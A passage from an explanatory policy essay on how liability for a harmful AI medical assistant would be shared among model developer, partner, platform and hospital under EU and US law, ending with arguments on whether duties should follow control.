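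The developer could be liable as the maker of a defective component, but only if the original model was defective and made the assistant defective. Running both models on her case would help show whether that happened. If the original suggested a blood clot and the partner's version suggested a strained muscle, the partner's training looks like the cause. If both made the same mistake, the case against the developer is stronger, though the developer could reply that it had warned the partner not to use the model for diagnosis.

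The platform has the best defence if it ran the right model with the right settings. If it substituted an older version or left out a safety check that the assistant needed, the patient could argue that the platform's service was a defective component. The partner might also have a claim under its contract with the platform, up to any liability cap the partner had accepted.

The hospital would mainly face a malpractice claim under national law. If the partner's instructions told doctors to order a blood test before ruling out a clot and the doctor skipped the test, the hospital would have a weak defence, and the partner could argue that its product would have been safe if used correctly. If the hospital had retrained the assistant without the partner's approval, the law could treat the hospital as the manufacturer.

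If several companies are liable for the same harm under the directive, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. The companies must then divide the cost among themselves. A partner that accepted a cap of 12 months' fees on what it can recover may bear most of the cost, even if the original model largely caused the harm.

The evidence could be gone before the patient sues. She generally has three years to sue after she learns of the harm, the defect and who is responsible, but the AI Act requires the hospital to keep the assistant's logs for only six months. The hospital should therefore save the assistant's answer and the exact model version in her medical record. The partner should keep old versions of the model so that experts can test them later.

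### The same case in the United States

The US has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's roles, so the patient would rely mostly on state law. She could bring several kinds of claim:

- **Malpractice**, if the doctor or hospital failed to provide reasonable care.
- **Negligence**, if the partner, developer or platform was careless in designing, testing or running its part.
- **Product liability**, if the design was defective or the warnings were inadequate.
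- **Breach of warranty or consumer-protection law**, if a company made false promises about the product.

American courts haven't resolved whether AI software is a product. In May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims proceed against a chatbot company, and against Google as the alleged maker of a component. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a verdict. The ruling could still help a patient who wants to sue the developer behind a partner's product, but other courts don't have to follow it.

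The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Section 520(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act exempts certain tools that support health professionals. To qualify, a tool must let the professional review the basis for its recommendations instead of relying mainly on the software, and it can't analyse medical images or signals. OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT for Healthcare closely match these conditions. In them, OpenAI tells users not to rely "primarily or solely" on the product's answers or use it on medical images or heart traces.

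If the partner's assistant shows the doctor which symptoms and guidelines led to its suggestion, it might qualify for the exemption. It probably wouldn't qualify if it gave only a diagnosis or also read scans.

FDA approval can affect the lawsuit too. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the most demanding form of approval blocks many state-law claims against a device's manufacturer. Manufacturers get much less protection for devices cleared through the more common route, which involves showing that the device resembles an existing one. In many states, the partner could also argue that it only had to warn the doctor, who was then responsible for informing the patient.

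The patient can demand documents from the companies before trial, so she may get much of the evidence that the European directive would give her. But she normally has to prove the defect without the directive's presumptions, and expert witnesses are expensive. An American jury could award much higher damages than a European court would.

### Should duties follow control or stay with the developer?

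One argument is that responsibility should follow control, so the organisation able to prevent a harm should be responsible for preventing it. A developer can't make sure that a hospital removes former staff's access, for example, and the hospital can't repair the model's weights. OpenAI's user rules for GPT-Rosalind fit this principle well, but AWS's rule on generated content fits it badly, although customers do control how they use an answer.

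But companies can choose how much control to keep. If responsibility followed control alone, a developer could reduce its liability by releasing the weights or by arranging not to see how a partner used its model. A hospital using the model would then have more legal responsibility without understanding the model any better. Anthropic's lack of access to the Pentagon's Claude Gov prompts was part of the security arrangement, but another developer could give up access to reduce its liability.

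There are also practical reasons to leave more responsibility with the developer, which knows the most about the model and can help thousands of customers with one repair. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations can lose accuracy as they pass from one company to the next, and that a developer's early design choices affect products that others build later. A partner may therefore be unable to find or correct a problem it has inherited.

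Making the developer responsible for everything would cause problems too. The developer doesn't examine patients or know which warnings a hospital has ignored. It might respond by banning medical uses or selling only to large hospitals that could pay for their own mistakes. A partner that expected the developer to pay for every error would also have less reason to test its own product.

In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) expect that governments will need to make original developers reduce the risks of later modifications, for example by restricting which changes customers can make. They also see a case for regulating modifiers directly where modifiers could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level, but warn that there are many modifiers and that broad rules could discourage useful work. Hacker and Holweg put more emphasis on cooperation,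 including joint testing of the original and modified models and a public database of modifications.

By default, the developer should probably be responsible for the model's basic behaviour, for documenting its known weaknesses and for telling customers when the model changes. Responsibility for a particular risk should pass to a partner or customer only if that organisation can control the risk and has received the information it needs to do so. A partner that trains a model further should be responsible for the effects, even when the training falls far below the Commission's threshold.

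Platforms need a clearer duty. If a platform runs a model whose safety depends on separate classifiers, the law should require it to run those classifiers or prove that its replacements work equally well. The developer should have to supply the original classifiers in a form the platform can use, along with a test that shows whether they are working.
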